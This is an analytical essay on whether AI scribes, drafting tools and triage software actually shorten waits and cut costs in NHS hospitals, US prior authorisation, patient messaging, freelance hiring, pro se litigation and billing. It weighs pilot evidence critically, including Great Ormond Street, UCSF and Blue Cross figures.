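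Several English hospitals have reported good results from their own pilots, mostly savings in clinicians' time. HTN's *Oxford University Hospitals shares evaluation of ambient voice pilots* (2026) reports that almost 90 percent of clinicians there said documentation took less time with one of four scribes. Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (2026) describes a pilot that helped free up clinicians' time. We can't tell from either finding whether patients waited less.

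### More patients per shift in London

The most ambitious British evaluation did count patients. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers nine sites, mostly in London, that used a scribe made by Tortus. The hospital ran the evaluation and had worked with Tortus since 2023, and the clinicians who took part had chosen to do so. At two of the sites, an emergency department and the ambulance service, the evaluators had figures on the number of patients:

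| Setting | Comparison | Time | Patients seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 24 clinicians, before and after | First note 7 minutes faster | 9.10 a shift, then 10.36 |
| Ambulance service, by telephone | 656 assessments with the scribe, 23,044 by other staff without | 15 minutes a call, against 17 | 2.3 an hour, against 2.0 |
| Ambulance service, in person | 7 clinicians, before and after | 55.6 minutes a patient, down from 58.4 | 0.7 percent fewer a shift |

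The increase in the emergency department is large but arithmetically possible. A doctor who sees 9.1 patients in an eight-hour shift has about 53 minutes for each. An economic analysis of the same pilot put documentation at 12 minutes a patient before the scribe and about half that with it. By Amdahl's law, halving a task that takes nearly a quarter of the time lets a doctor see about 13 percent more patients, or 10.3 a shift. But that requires doctors to spend all the saved time on more patients, and a patient to be waiting whenever a doctor is free.

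It is less clear that the department as a whole treated more people. The 24 clinicians were part of a staff of 90 and may have taken patients their colleagues would otherwise have seen. A busier season could also explain part of the rise. The much larger American study summarised on the MGRI blog found no such gain.

The London evaluation also found a 7.45 percent fall in the time from a clinician taking on a patient to the decision that the patient could go home or be admitted. That period excludes the wait to be seen and, for admitted patients, the wait for a bed. If a patient waits three hours for a doctor, spends two hours under the doctor's care and then waits five hours for a bed, cutting the middle part by 7.45 percent saves nine minutes out of ten hours. The doctor may then reach the next patient sooner, which could shorten the wait to be seen, but the hospital would have to measure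 that wait to know.

The ambulance results show that saving time on each patient does not always let clinicians see more patients. Clinicians who visited patients saved almost three minutes on each, yet saw slightly fewer per shift. At four or five patients a shift, they saved less than 15 minutes in total, too little for another job, which takes nearly an hour plus the drive. Staff who assessed patients by telephone could go straight to the next call, which may be why they did better. The evaluation did not compare them with their own earlier work, so they may also have been faster than their colleagues before they had the scribe.

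TORTUS's *What witchcraft is this?* presents the ambulance results more favourably, with a headline rise of 25 percent in patients per shift for staff in solo response vehicles. This appears to be the change in the median for five clinicians, from four patients to five. Their mean rose from 4.25 to 4.5, or 5.9 percent. When clinicians see only four or five patients a shift, a very small change can move the median by a whole patient.

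Great Ormond Street also commissioned a national projection from the York Health Economics Consortium, which estimated that England could handle 9,259 additional emergency attendances a day, worth £658 million a year. The economists assumed that doctors can reuse 80 percent of the time they save. They also calculated the daily figure as if all 11,055 of England's full-time-equivalent emergency doctors worked a shift on the same day. If each doctor worked the 220 shifts a year that the economists assume elsewhere, the average would be about 5,600 additional attendances a day. The larger problem is that once emergency doctors have caught up with the people in the waiting room, saving more time leads to shorter queues or quieter shifts, not more attendances. The economists caution that the data came from one hospital and a small number of clinicians.

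The evaluation's evidence on letters is more modest but fits Amdahl's law well. One clinician usually took about three weeks to finish the letters from a clinic, but finished them within a few days when using the scribe. Another said that letters used to take weeks to dictate, type, correct and send, and "now the GP has the letter by the next day in many cases", so the GP can start a prescription or blood test sooner. If that is typical, patients whose GP is waiting for instructions could benefit a great deal. However, these are recollections from interviews, which a hospital could easily check by comparing each appointment's date with the date its letter went out.

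Hospitals have often skipped checks like this. From 2008, 70 percent of acute wards in England adopted a programme called "releasing time to care". In *Does ambient voice technology in healthcare really save time?*, Peek, Woodward and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody robustly evaluated whether it freed up any time.

Better evidence on scribes may come from an independent study of four NHS trusts, with results expected in February 2027. Morris, Shand and colleagues (2026) set out the plan in *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*. Where the data are good enough, they intend to measure the days from referral to first attendance, the share of letters sent on the same day and the number of patients seen. They will not be able to randomise, so they plan to compare clinics with and without scribes, or to look for a change in the trend after a scribe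 is introduced. For the trend analysis, they want data from at least a year before the scribe's introduction and six months after. If the backlog is large, six months may be too short for a small gain in capacity to noticeably shorten the wait.

### Discharge summaries and hospital beds

A discharge summary, which tells the patient's own doctor what happened in hospital, can delay more than one person. The Independent reported that patients in England cannot go home until someone completes it, and that an AI tool for drafting it could prevent hours of delays. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, said the tool would cut waiting times.

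Faster discharge summaries could free beds in a full hospital. If 20 patients a day each leave three hours earlier, they free 60 bed-hours, the equivalent of two and a half beds, for people waiting in the emergency department. But patients will leave earlier only if the summary is what delays them. A patient who also needs medicines from the pharmacy may leave sooner if the pharmacist works from the summary, but one who is waiting for a place in a care home will not.

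It also matters whether the summary is late because it takes long to write or because the doctor is busy elsewhere. Suppose a junior doctor finishes the ward round at noon and then writes eight summaries. If a tool saves a minute on each, the last patient leaves eight minutes earlier. Writing the summaries the evening before would save that patient far more time, whether or not the doctor used AI.

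Even a saving of one minute may be optimistic. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 2026) randomly assigned eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital in Japan to edit AI drafts or write from scratch, using six simulated patient records. The doctors' own department had helped to develop the tool. With AI drafts, discharge summaries took 59 seconds less, but letters referring discharged patients to another doctor took 53 seconds more. Neither difference was statistically significant, and only 17 doctors completed the trial.

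Without AI, the referral letters took only about three minutes to write. The doctors had just written a summary of the same case and could copy text from the record, so checking an AI draft may well have taken longer than writing the letter. Experts rated the edited AI documents higher on most measures of quality. The trial used a small, fast model from early 2025, and newer ones might need less editing. Because the patients were simulated, the trial could not measure length of stay.

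Other studies of AI summaries also focused on the text. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries and gave the AI and physician versions similar total scores. Both reviewers trusted 95.5 percent of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3 percent of the AI ones. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised accounts of 100 hospital stays to a set standard, changing 31.5 percent of the AI text and 44.8 percent of the text by other physicians. These results are encouraging for quality, but they don't show that patients will go home earlier.

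The English tool also seems to have no published length-of-stay results, and accounts of its progress conflict. Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reported in March that Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust, had used it since August 2025. The following month, minutes in NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026) recorded that the tool's data protection assessment could not be finalised until the product reached pilot stage. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) then described it as live at two London trusts. Doctors at Chelsea and Westminster may have used it for over a year, so the trust could compare how long patients stay, and what time of day they leave, on wards with and without the tool.

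### Sorting referrals

An AI tool that sorts referral letters by urgency could replace some of the specialist's triage. In Ruth's invented timetable, instant triage would save at most five days out of 90, and would mainly change which patients wait.

If the clinic sees the same number of patients as before, seeing some of them sooner makes the others wait longer. Suppose 100 patients would each wait 90 days, and a tool picks out ten urgent ones, who are then seen after 14 days. Those ten wait 760 fewer days in total, and the other 90 each wait about eight days longer. That is probably worthwhile if the tool has picked the right ten, but the average wait is still 90 days. A hospital would have to report both the average wait and the wait for urgent patients to show that the tool helped those patients without shortening waits overall.

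Sorting can shorten the average wait if it takes people out of the queue. If the tool helps a specialist find, among the 95 weekly referrals, two that the GP could manage with written advice, arrivals fall to 93. In the simple queue model, this cuts the mean time by 29 percent, the same as adding two appointments. The tool could also catch letters addressed to the wrong clinic. A patient who waits 70 days to see the wrong specialist has to start again, and has used a slot that somebody else needed.

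A trial of such a tool should therefore count how many referrals leave the queue and how many come back, and report urgent and routine waits separately. The tool's agreement with a specialist about urgency is easier to measure, but high agreement doesn't show that anyone was seen sooner.

Some NHS trusts already use a simpler way to take people off their lists, which is to ask them whether they still need an appointment. NHS England's *NHS FDP supporting patients to be seen faster in London and Cumbria* reports that London North West contacted more than 5,400 patients and removed up to 14 percent per campaign, freeing more than 500 appointments. North Cumbria sent 16,145 texts and removed 876 people, or about 5 percent. These are the trusts' own figures, and they don't show how much sooner the remaining patients were seen.

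Still, the effect could be large. In the clinic with 1,300 people waiting, removing 14 percent of them from the list would immediately cut the wait from about 90 days to 78. Adding two appointments a week would take more than a year to shorten the wait by as much.

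## Counting the work that lands on the recipient

A tool that makes referral letters quicker to write can lengthen a waiting list if doctors then send more of them, and somebody at the clinic has to read each one. Most studies of drafting tools time only the writer. The full cost is

total cost = number of documents × (writer's cost + reader's cost)

A drafting tool saves the writer time, but by making writing easier it can also lead people to produce more documents, and longer ones that take more time to read. That extra reading time should be counted for every reader. The better scribe in the UCLA trial saved 23 seconds per note. If its notes were also longer, and three colleagues each took eight more seconds to read one, the extra reading would cancel out the saving.

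The formula leaves out the value of the documents. An extra request to an insurer costs both sides money, but it may get a patient a drug she needs. A rise in total cost therefore doesn't prove waste, though it does contradict a claim that the tool has made the paperwork cheaper overall.

### Prior authorisation

According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's April 2026 report on administrative AI, each cycle of a prior authorisation request costs the provider $20 to $30 and the insurer $40 to $50. A cycle is one submission and the insurer's handling of it. The figures come from a 2024 paper, so they predate many of the AI tools now on sale.

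Suppose AI cut the provider's cost from $25 to $5 while the insurer's stayed at $45. The $5 and the $15 for an insurer with AI in the last row of the table are both assumptions.

| | Requests | Provider pays | Insurer pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | $2,500 | $4,500 | $7,000 |
| Provider uses AI | 100 | $500 | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| Provider uses AI and sends 40 percent more | 140 | $700 | $6,300 | $7,000 |
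| Both use AI, with 40 percent more requests | 140 | $700 | $2,100 | $2,800 |

With 40 percent more requests, the combined saving disappears. The provider still pays $1,800 less than before, while the insurer pays $1,800 more, so the provider has no financial reason to send fewer. The increase that cancels the saving depends on the true costs per request. It is 27 percent if the provider's initial cost is $20 and the insurer's is $50, and 56 percent if they are $30 and $40.

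Appeals alone probably wouldn't raise the volume that much. Insurers initially deny about one request in ten, according to the institute, and patients or doctors appeal 12 percent of denials in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. If those rates held everywhere, 1,000 requests would lead to 100 denials and 12 appeals. If AI made appeals so easy that every denial was appealed once, the total number of requests and appeals would rise from 1,012 to 1,100, or about 9 percent. An appeal probably takes more work than a routine request, but a 40 percent rise would still require repeated exchanges about the same patient, or many requests that nobody would have made before. Some of the extra appeals would be worth making, since 82 percent of Medicare Advantage appeals succeed.

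Some people in the industry say they are seeing repeated exchanges. In January 2026 the institute held a workshop for senior people from health systems, insurers, technology developers, investment firms and federal agencies. It concluded that AI may lower each organisation's cost of handling requests but has not lowered the cost of the system. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated messages go back and forth, multiplying the communications about each request. One provider complained that bots "don't get tired of asking questions", so the queue for review kept growing.

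This testimony is useful but weak evidence. The workshop took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. That encourages candour, but outsiders can't check the accounts. The report gives no count of messages per request before and after AI. Its conclusion is also firmer than its evidence allows. Elsewhere it says only that there is no evidence yet of a lower average cost once the software's price is included, and that it is too soon to tell whether that price cancels the savings. Still, insurers and vendors took part, and would have had good reason to mention a system-wide saving if they had measured one.

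Insurers and vendors argue that AI on both sides makes each decision cheaper, because providers send more complete requests with less effort, and insurers sort requests by complexity and handle more of them. Total costs can then fall even if the number of requests rises. If the two sides' costs per request fell to $5 and $15, requests could grow to three and a half times their old number before the saving disappeared, leaving aside licence fees.

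Better requests could also mean fewer cycles. Optum, which sells an automated system for drug requests, reported 88 percent fewer appeals and 68 percent fewer denials for missing information in a single pilot with the Cleveland Clinic. At the rates above, 88 percent fewer appeals would remove only about 1 percent of all cycles, so most of the benefit would have to come from avoiding resubmissions and from the high cost of each appeal avoided.

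More than 50 insurers have also pledged to answer at least 80 percent of electronic requests with complete documentation in real time by 2027. Only 40 percent of prior authorisation transactions are automated now, so unless that share rises, the pledge would cover at most about a third of requests, mostly the easy ones. The expensive cases are those where the doctor and insurer disagree about whether the patient needs the treatment, and a better-written request may not resolve the disagreement.

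### Drafting replies to patients

When software drafts a doctor's reply to a patient, the doctor has to read both the patient's message and the draft, then decide whether the draft is right. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, the electronic health record company Epic announced a pilot of such drafts in April 2023, and many American health systems have since adopted them.

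*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a partly randomised study of 122 primary care physicians at UC San Diego, one of the first hospitals to try such drafts. The software drafted replies to general questions and to questions about refills, test results and paperwork. Of the 52 physicians who volunteered, 25 chosen at random got the drafts immediately and the other 27 got them three weeks later. The remaining 70 physicians never had them.

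Across 10,679 replies, physicians with access to drafts spent 21.8 percent longer reading before they began to reply (95 percent interval 5.2 to 41.0). They spent 5.9 percent less time on the reply itself, though this could be chance, and their replies were 17.9 percent longer. The typical physician in this group had been spending 26 seconds reading and 70 replying. For that physician, the changes add about six seconds of reading and cut about four seconds of replying, so the physician saves no time and the patient has more to read.

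The reading result may overstate how much the drafts slowed physicians' reading. In the three weeks before they received the drafts, physicians in the delayed group also slowed down, from a median of 25 seconds to 29, while the first group went from 26 to 31. Something other than the drafts may have contributed, such as harder messages or physicians knowing they were being measured.

One example shows why the drafts saved so little. A patient wrote about elbow pain, and the software drafted 103 words suggesting that an x-ray or physiotherapy might be necessary. The physician's 59-word reply kept the first sentence, explained that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, and asked the patient to come for an examination first. Some physicians also complained that the drafts recommended appointments too often. When a busy doctor sends such a draft unchanged, it saves a minute of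 writing but adds a patient to the appointment queue.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch study from 2025, found a similar trade-off. Clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft took 53 seconds before starting to reply and 74 seconds to write. Those who began with a blank reply took 34 seconds to start and 88 to write. Total time was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians who opened a draft and then discarded almost all of it took 171 seconds. Taken at face value, a useful draft saved 4 seconds and a useless one added 14, so nearly four in five drafts would have to be useful for the tool to save any time overall. But clinicians chose when to use a draft, and the messages they answered from scratch may have been different.

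Later reviews describe much the same pattern. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* found seven studies of drafts in live use and 16 that used simulated messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

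Evaluators often rated the drafts at least as clear and informative as clinicians' replies, and several studies found them more empathetic, so a worried patient may value the extra length. Many of these studies used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Newer models' drafts should need less correction, but that would reduce the time spent writing more than the time spent reading.

### Sorting messages before the doctor sees them

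Inbox triage can save the doctor from both reading and answering a message, because someone else handles it. Whether it lowers the total cost depends on how many messages it diverts, what the other person's time costs, and how many of those messages come back to the doctor.

At 96 seconds each, based on the San Diego medians for reading and replying, 100 messages would take a doctor 160 minutes. If a tool sends 30 of them to a nurse who handles them completely, the doctor saves 48 minutes. A nurse who needs twice as long for each spends 96 minutes, so the clinic saves money only if an hour of her time costs less than half as much as the doctor's. If she has to pass ten of the 30 back, the doctor saves only 32 minutes and the nurse has read those ten for nothing. These shares are invented, but a clinic can count its own. It has to include the nurse's time, or it will repeat the mistake at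 Duke, where physicians' inboxes got lighter partly because work moved to nurses.

Even a few routing mistakes can be serious. A patient may ask for a refill and mention chest pain in the last line. If the tool labels the message as a refill request, it may wait in a clerk's queue until the next day. A fair test of the Kaiser Permanente tool's emergency label is how many true emergencies it misses. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this because emergencies are rare, so a tool that never flagged any would still be right about nearly every message.

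### When a good cover letter stops meaning anything

The formula also leaves out the information readers lose when software does the writing. They could often learn something from the effort a person had put into a document.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how this kind of signal works. Suppose a skilled programmer can write a specific, sensible proposal for a job in ten minutes, while a weak programmer would need two hours. Only the skilled programmer thinks it's worth the time, so an employer who sees a specific proposal can guess that its writer is skilled. Once software writes both proposals in seconds, the employer can no longer tell the two programmers apart from their proposals.

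Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for short coding jobs with a price and a written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before AI writing became common, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on fit raised the applicant's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Better-fitted proposals reflected more effort, and effort predicted that the worker would complete the job. After AI writing spread, the same improvement in fit was worth a much smaller price difference to employers, and fit no longer predicted completion.

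The economists then modelled the same market with no written signal at all. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. This is an extreme case, and real employers can look for other clues.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same site behaved after April 2023, when the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that wrote their cover letters. The data cover more than 5 million bids. Workers used the button for 16.8 percent of letters and sent over three quarters of those within a minute. The link between a tailored letter and a callback (the employer starting a private chat) weakened by 52 percent. It weakened by 36 percent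 even for letters written without the button, so workers who still made the effort got less credit for it.

Employers instead relied more on reputation scores, whose link with callbacks rose by 22 percent. The share of jobs filled or completed on the site did not visibly change, and neither did pay. This is consistent with the simulation, which predicted only a 1.5 percent fall in hiring and mainly a change in who gets the work. It also suggests that employers adapted quickly. But Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and other visible facts explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability, so employers may have switched to a much poorer guide to ability. Newcomers, who have no reputation yet, are likely to lose most.

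A specialist reading referral letters could have the same problem. A GP who is worried about a patient may write a longer, more careful letter than usual, and the specialist may notice. If software makes every letter long and careful, the specialist loses that clue, and the GP has to state the urgency outright.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

A complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, used to be hard to write without a lawyer. For two decades, people represented themselves in about 11 percent of civil cases in American federal courts, excluding prisoners' cases. That share reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers barely changed.

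The work inside each case grew too. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which are the filings, orders and hearings that a court lists for each case. In the first 180 days, a self-represented case averaged 16.9 entries before AI and 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. Entries per court from these cases rose by 158 percent, which works out as about 87 percent more cases with 38 percent more entries in each. Lawyers' cases also had 23 percent more entries. Cases took no longer to finish, so the courts have somehow absorbed the extra work so far.

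The evidence that AI caused the growth is good but not conclusive. The growth is concentrated in case types where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly appears in patents or securities fraud. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, some of them written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026.

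Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that household debt was growing over the same period, that federal agencies stopped bringing many cases on people's behalf in 2025, and that AI detectors are unreliable. The debt objection is the weakest. People who fall behind on payments mostly get sued, so rising debt should mainly add defendants, but the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled while the number of self-represented defendants fell. Only one of 800 older complaints was wrongly flagged as AI-written, which answers much of the worry about detectors. The objection about federal agencies is harder to dismiss, because fewer agency cases would push people to sue for themselves, and the largest yearly jump came in 2025.

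Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, tested whether complaints that read like AI text do better in court. He scored self-represented complaints in civil rights and similar cases on features such as even sentence lengths and words that AI overuses. The complaints flagged as AI-like cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4 for the others. Yet courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged complaints, against 53.6 percent of the rest, and the flagged complaints won no more often. Citations may once have suggested that somebody had researched the case, but a judge can't rely on that now.

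Shah and Levy found almost no change in the overall mix of outcomes, which is compatible with this result. If about one complaint in seven is AI-written and the dismissal rate for those is 7.5 percentage points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one percentage point.

With more cases and the same mix of outcomes, more people also get something. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, and Georgetown Law points out that self-represented people now lose outright somewhat less often. Some of them presumably had good claims that they previously had no way to bring. The courts' extra work has brought real benefits, but the benefits are less clear when an insurer and a hospital use software to dispute a form.

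The growth extends beyond the courts that Shah and Levy studied. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford finding that more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, show signs of AI use. The companies being sued also pay lawyers to read what is filed against them. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, cites a law firm's count showing that self-represented employment suits rose by 49 percent in a year.

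### Limits, fees, forms and automated reading

Recipients can respond by limiting the number of documents, making them dearer to send, or making them cheaper to read.

Freelancer.com already limited free members to six bids a month and subscribers on the cheaper plans to 50 or 100. Cui and colleagues think this may be why bids did not surge after the writing button was introduced. LinkedIn, by contrast, reported 45 percent more applications in a year. The limits protected employers' reading time, but they did not stop cover letters from becoming less informative. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* went further and closed to submissions for a while in 2023, after receiving five times the usual number.

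Courts can't refuse all new cases, so they restrict individuals. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court stopped a disbarred lawyer from filing anything further on his own behalf in his case (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). A month earlier a judge in British Columbia had warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Such orders restrict one person at a time, after the court has already read many of that person's filings.

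Fees have not held back the growth in lawsuits. Filing a federal case costs $405, and courts waive this for people who can't afford it. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent in Cohen-Sasson's data, which implies that about three quarters of the growth came from people who paid. The fee applies once per case, so it doesn't discourage extra motions. A higher fee might deter more filings, but it would sort people by what they can afford, whereas the effort filing used to take sorted them partly by how much they cared.

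Requiring the sender to check the text restores some of the old effort. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that a federal appeals court now requires human review of every filing that uses AI. The rule is weeks old, so its effect is unknown. It should reduce invented citations if people obey it, but a court would have trouble telling a careful review from a quick glance.

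Structured forms are easier to read because they put the same fact in the same place every time. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, the share of complaints flagged as AI-written rose by 4.3 percentage points on standard court forms and by 13.9 points among complaints written freely. This gap doesn't show that people with a form use AI less, because the form's fixed wording makes AI text harder to detect. Forms haven't kept the number of self-represented cases down either, since self-representation grew most in the types of case that have many standard forms. Neither study of the federal courts measured whether forms save judges time.

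The remaining option is to let software do the reading. Insurers already use it to sort requests by complexity, and the bot wars are one result. Courts have been slower. Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* describes a tool that Stanford researchers are building for Los Angeles courts. It checks requests for default judgments in debt cases, which are made when the person sued has not responded. Federal guidance from 2024 bars judges from using AI to draft opinions, and only Congress can add judgeships. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing the ban or sending simple cases to lower courts, though those courts may be just as busy.

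## Separating more care from higher bills

American practices can charge more for a visit when the note is fuller, so an AI scribe that writes fuller notes can raise spending even if the patient gets the same care.

### One visit at two prices

Suppose Ruth's doctor compares a new heart tracing with an old one and considers sending her to hospital that day, but decides that an urgent referral is safe. At seven that evening the doctor types three lines: palpitations, heart tracing done, refer to cardiology. American rules set the billing level of an office visit by the time the doctor spent or the difficulty of the decisions, and the practice can bill only for what the note supports. The three lines might support level 3, which earns 1.30 wRVUs.

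With a scribe, the physician explains the decision to Ruth aloud, so the draft note includes the possible danger, the comparison of the tracings and the reason for not admitting her. Those details may support billing at level 5, worth 2.80 wRVUs. At Medicare's 2025 rate of about $32 a unit, that would raise payment for the physician's work from $42 to $91, not counting payment for the practice's overheads. If Ruth pays a fifth of the bill, the longer note costs her about $10 more. Her insurer pays the rest and may recover it through next year's premiums.

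A two-level jump is large, but smaller ones work the same way. In *Everyone agrees AI scribes are increasing health care costs* (Trang, 2026), Bobby DuPre, a chief medical information officer at the Louisiana health system FMOL Health, says burnt-out doctors often write the minimum needed to send a bill, which usually means level 3. He says the scribe's fuller notes show that some of those visits qualified for level 4 or 5. Some scribes also suggest codes, for example by flagging that the doctor discussed a urinary infection but left it off the diagnosis list.

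Something similar happens with hospital stays. Insurers usually pay a set price for each stay, based on its diagnosis-related group. Many groups have higher-priced tiers for patients with complications or other illnesses, and a single secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia after childbirth, can move a stay into a higher tier. Coding software searches notes and laboratory results for diagnoses that staff have missed.

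### How to tell the reasons apart

Coding intensity can rise because doctors start billing for work they already did, as in Ruth's case. Doctors may also be doing more, perhaps treating her blood pressure in the same visit because they no longer have to type. Or the bill may claim more than happened, as when a draft records an examination that nobody carried out. Each leaves different evidence:

| Evidence | Care previously under-billed | Care newly delivered | Unsupported coding |
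|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and treatments per patient | No change | Usually more | No change |
| Time per visit | No change | Usually longer | No change |
| Audit against what happened | Supports the bill | Supports the bill | Contradicts the bill |

Counting treatments and timing visits can show whether care has changed. If care hasn't changed, only an audit can separate a fair correction from a false claim. The auditor needs more than the note, because a bill based on a wrong note will still match that note. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, suggest comparing random notes with the audio, which is possible only if the hospital keeps its recordings.

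Insurers could also make the treatment test less reliable by using it to decide what to pay for. Dai told Trang that if insurers pay for a diagnosis only when they see a treatment, clinicians may start giving treatment that patients don't need.

### Billing at UCSF

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, between January 2023 and April 2025. It used difference-in-differences to compare the 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with the rest.

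Each week, adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (95 percent interval 0.86 to 2.75) and had 0.80 more visits (0.05 to 1.56). They also billed 0.04 more units per visit (0.02 to 0.07). Insurers denied the same proportion of claims as before.

UCSF describes the weekly changes as 5.8 percent more units and 2.8 percent more visits, which implies a starting point of about 31 units and 29 visits a week, or 1.1 units a visit. At that rate, the extra visits would account for about 0.9 of the 1.81 added units, or half, and higher billing per visit would account for the rest. This split is very rough because, given the interval for visits, the extra visits could account for almost none of the increase or nearly all of it.

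An extra 0.04 units per visit is worth about $1.30 at Medicare's rate. If these are the same work units as in Ruth's example, billing one visit in 38 at level 5 instead of level 3 would produce this increase. The comparison accounted for visit length and the patient's other illnesses, so longer visits or sicker patients are less likely explanations. But Holmgren and colleagues did not count treatments or audit the notes, and they leave open whether physicians provided more services, coded more accurately or overcharged.

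The unchanged denial rate is weak evidence that the bills were right. Insurers may pay a claim because it looks plausible, and they may not record a denial when they pay at a lower level. The data also end before the insurer Cigna began downgrading claims automatically in October 2025.

UCSF did not require adopters to see more patients, and before they got the scribe, their billing had followed a similar trend to their colleagues'. But adopters chose whether and when to use the scribe, so the study has the same weakness as the larger JAMA study of five centres.

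The 1.81 units come to $3,044 a year for each physician. That assumes 52 working weeks, and a physician who takes six weeks off would bring in about $2,700. On the other hand, private insurers generally pay more than Medicare. Vendors and their customers report much larger gains:

| Source of the figure | Extra revenue per clinician per month |
|---|---|
| JAMA study, five medical centres | $167 |
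| Holmgren and colleagues, UCSF | $254 |
| FMOL Health, from more level 4 visits with the scribe Suki | $862 |
| A health system described by the Peterson Health Technology Institute | $1,004 |
| Suki's own claim | up to $1,688 |

Only the two lowest figures come from a comparison with clinicians who had no scribe. The $1,004 figure appears in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's April report but comes from a study of Suki's customers, as does a claim that FMOL clinicians saw 22 percent more patients. Visit levels were already rising before scribes arrived, so simple before-and-after comparisons overstate the scribes' effect. The health systems that agree to appear in a vendor's report are also likely to be the satisfied ones.

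Data covering a longer period have a similar problem. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes an analysis of six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Their office visits shifted towards levels 4 and 5 between 2018 and 2024, but the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. Trilliant Health, which did the analysis, adds that doctors may have underbilled in the past, partly for fear of breaking the federal law against false claims.

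### The Blue Cross estimates

The best-known estimate, which covers hospital stays, comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of 31 insurance companies that cover more than 100 million people. In September 2026 the association said that more complex coding had added $942 million to its companies' costs. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that this is the extra cost in 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023. Spread over 100 million people, it is less than $5 a person each year.

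About 70 percent of the total, or $653 million, came from secondary diagnoses. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, for example, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and recorded cases of excess acid in the body rose by 33 percent. Hospitals also diagnosed more anaemia but did not give more blood transfusions. The association pointed out that a single laboratory value can suggest such a diagnosis, which makes the diagnosis easy for software to find.

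Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) give more detail on the method in an earlier edition from March 2026, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. They analysed claims from April 2022 to March 2025, looking only at types of stay with more than one price tier. They calculated what these stays would have cost in 2024–25 if the share in the more expensive tiers had stayed at its 2022–23 level, and called the difference from the actual cost the cost of greater coding complexity. This removes the effect of rising prices, but if patients really became sicker, the calculation would count that as coding too.

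To check for this, Wennberg and colleagues looked at women admitted to give birth. They separated hospitals where anaemia diagnoses had grown by more than 30 percent from the others:

| | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia recorded, fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Anaemia recorded, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusions, fast-growing hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Transfusions, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

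The recorded rate of anaemia among new mothers tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others, and a real difference in illness is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The hospitals where it tripled had started at half the others' rate, so they may have been missing real cases. Catching up with the others would explain about half of their rise. The rest of the rise, which took them well above the others, looks more suspicious.

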